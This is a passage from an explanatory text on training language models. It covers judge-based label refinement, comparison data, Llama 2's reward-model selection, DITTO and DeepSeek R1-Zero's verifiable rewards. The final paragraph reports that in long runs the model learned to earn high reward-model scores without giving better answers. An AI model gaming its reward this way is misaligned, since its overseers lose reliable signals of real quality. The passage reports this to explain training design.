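4. Replace the existing answer where the judge prefers the new one, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset. If the judge prefers more than that, start with its most confident choices.
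5. Train a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on the whole revised dataset.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat mistakes it has memorised, but is more likely to produce something different and better on prompts it hasn't trained on. Starting from a fresh copy lets the new model avoid errors the previous one learned.

A judge who chooses between the existing answer and a new one can improve the dataset without being very accurate. For example, if exactly one of the two answers is right for each of 100 prompts, and the new answer is the right one for 50 of them, a judge who is right 70% of the time replaces 35 wrong answers with right ones and 15 right answers with wrong ones. The dataset gains 20 correct answers. A judge who guesses leaves the number of correct answers unchanged on average.

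In all four simulated settings, label refinement improved the model more than DPO did. The judge was necessary, because replacing answers without any comparison made the models worse on every task. With a perfectly reliable judge, the revised answers became about as accurate as those of a model trained on correct answers, and sometimes more accurate.

In the experiment with people, workers made 1,000 comparisons for each method in each of two rounds, and each comparison took 30 seconds to a minute. This time the limit on replacements was 10%. Label refinement improved the model steadily. DPO with a small β improved it quickly at first and then stalled, while DPO with a large β improved it slowly. In both rounds, the workers chose the new answer with at least moderate confidence for more than 20% of the prompts. But they replaced fewer answers in the second round, so further rounds might help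 less.

Ye and colleagues point out two main limits. They tested only DPO, and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, as in InstructGPT, might work better when the comparisons are bad. Also, people in a hurry may make different mistakes from people who lack the skill. Their results with people most resembled the simulations with bad demonstrations and a reliable judge, which suggests that the workers could compare these answers well despite the time pressure. The method is therefore largely untested in the hardest case, where people can neither write a good answer nor recognise one. For example, if the demonstrators and the judges all believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the judges will reject "Canberra" whenever a model proposes it.

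### Judging answers instead of writing them

Comparing answers takes less time than writing them, and people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written, so a model trained on comparisons can surpass its demonstrators. For Llama 2, Meta generated several answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best, and fine-tuned Llama 2 on it. If a model writes an excellent answer 10% of the time, ten attempts will include at least one excellent answer 65% of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. Fine-tuning on the excellent answers that the reward model picks makes such answers more common.

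Using a reward model to pick out a language model's excellent answers works only if the reward model can recognize them. Llama 2's reward model for helpfulness matched annotators' choices 80.7% of the time when they judged one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time, little better than chance, when they judged the two nearly equal. If a model's answers to a prompt become more alike as it improves, further progress may therefore become harder.

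The reward model became less accurate as the language model changed, so annotators had to keep comparing the latest version's answers. Training only on the previous version's best answers made the third version worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues corrected this by bringing back the best answers from all earlier versions.

Sun (2024) claims in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations written by people or experts are always of much higher quality than comparison data. "Always" is too strong, given the random forest answer and the Llama 2 check of 180 examples. But an expert's demonstration is more useful than a comparison when the model never produces a good answer, because choosing between two bad answers doesn't show the model a good one.

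### Fewer than ten demonstrations

DITTO, a method that Shaikh, Lam and colleagues presented in *Show, Don't Tell* (2024), turns demonstrations into comparisons by assuming that the user's own text is better than anything the model writes for the same prompt. It therefore needs fewer than ten demonstrations. If a user supplies seven emails and the model writes ten versions of each, DITTO gets 70 comparisons without anyone having to judge them. The model trains on these pairs, for instance by DPO, then writes new versions for the next round. DITTO can also pair answers from different rounds and treat the later one as better.

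Shaikh, Lam and colleagues tested the method on emails, news articles and blog posts. Its win rates were on average 19 percentage points higher than those of the alternatives, which included ordinary SFT and putting the examples in the prompt.

DITTO's assumption that a demonstration is better than the model's own outputs is reasonable for personal style, since nobody writes more like a user than that user does, but much less reasonable for facts. If a demonstrator had explained "random forest" as a forest in nature, DITTO would rank that answer above every correct one the model produced. The 70 comparisons also contain no more information about the user than the seven emails used to make them. If all seven decline an invitation, the model may learn to decline invitations.

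### Rewards that need no demonstrator

A model can learn some tasks without demonstrations if a program can check its results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1, argues that imitating human reasoning prevents a model from finding better methods than humans use. To test this, DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero using reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning.

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. For mathematics, a program compared the final result with the known solution, and for programming, it ran the code on test cases. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

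Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Suppose 4 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while 12 are wrong and get 0. This ignores a second reward for the correct format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. During training it began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this.

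A majority vote among R1-Zero's answers raised the score further, to 86.7%. If the model had a 77.9% chance of solving each problem and its attempts were independent, a vote among 16 answers would be right about 99% of the time. The actual score was much lower because the model failed repeatedly on the same problems.

With rewards of this kind, the model learns nothing from comparing its 16 answers if all of them are wrong, because they all get the same reward. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts gets at least one right answer in only 15% of such groups. This may be one reason small models learned more from R1's traces than from reinforcement learning. The check also covers only the final result, so a correct number gets the same reward even if the reasoning behind it is faulty.

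R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To correct this, DeepSeek began training R1 with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance.

A program cannot check the answers to many requests, such as a request for a tactful letter to a grieving friend. For these, DeepSeek used reward models trained on judgements of which answers were more helpful or safe. The company had avoided such models for mathematics and programming because, in long training runs, the language model learned to earn high scores without giving better answers. It therefore used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of R1's training.
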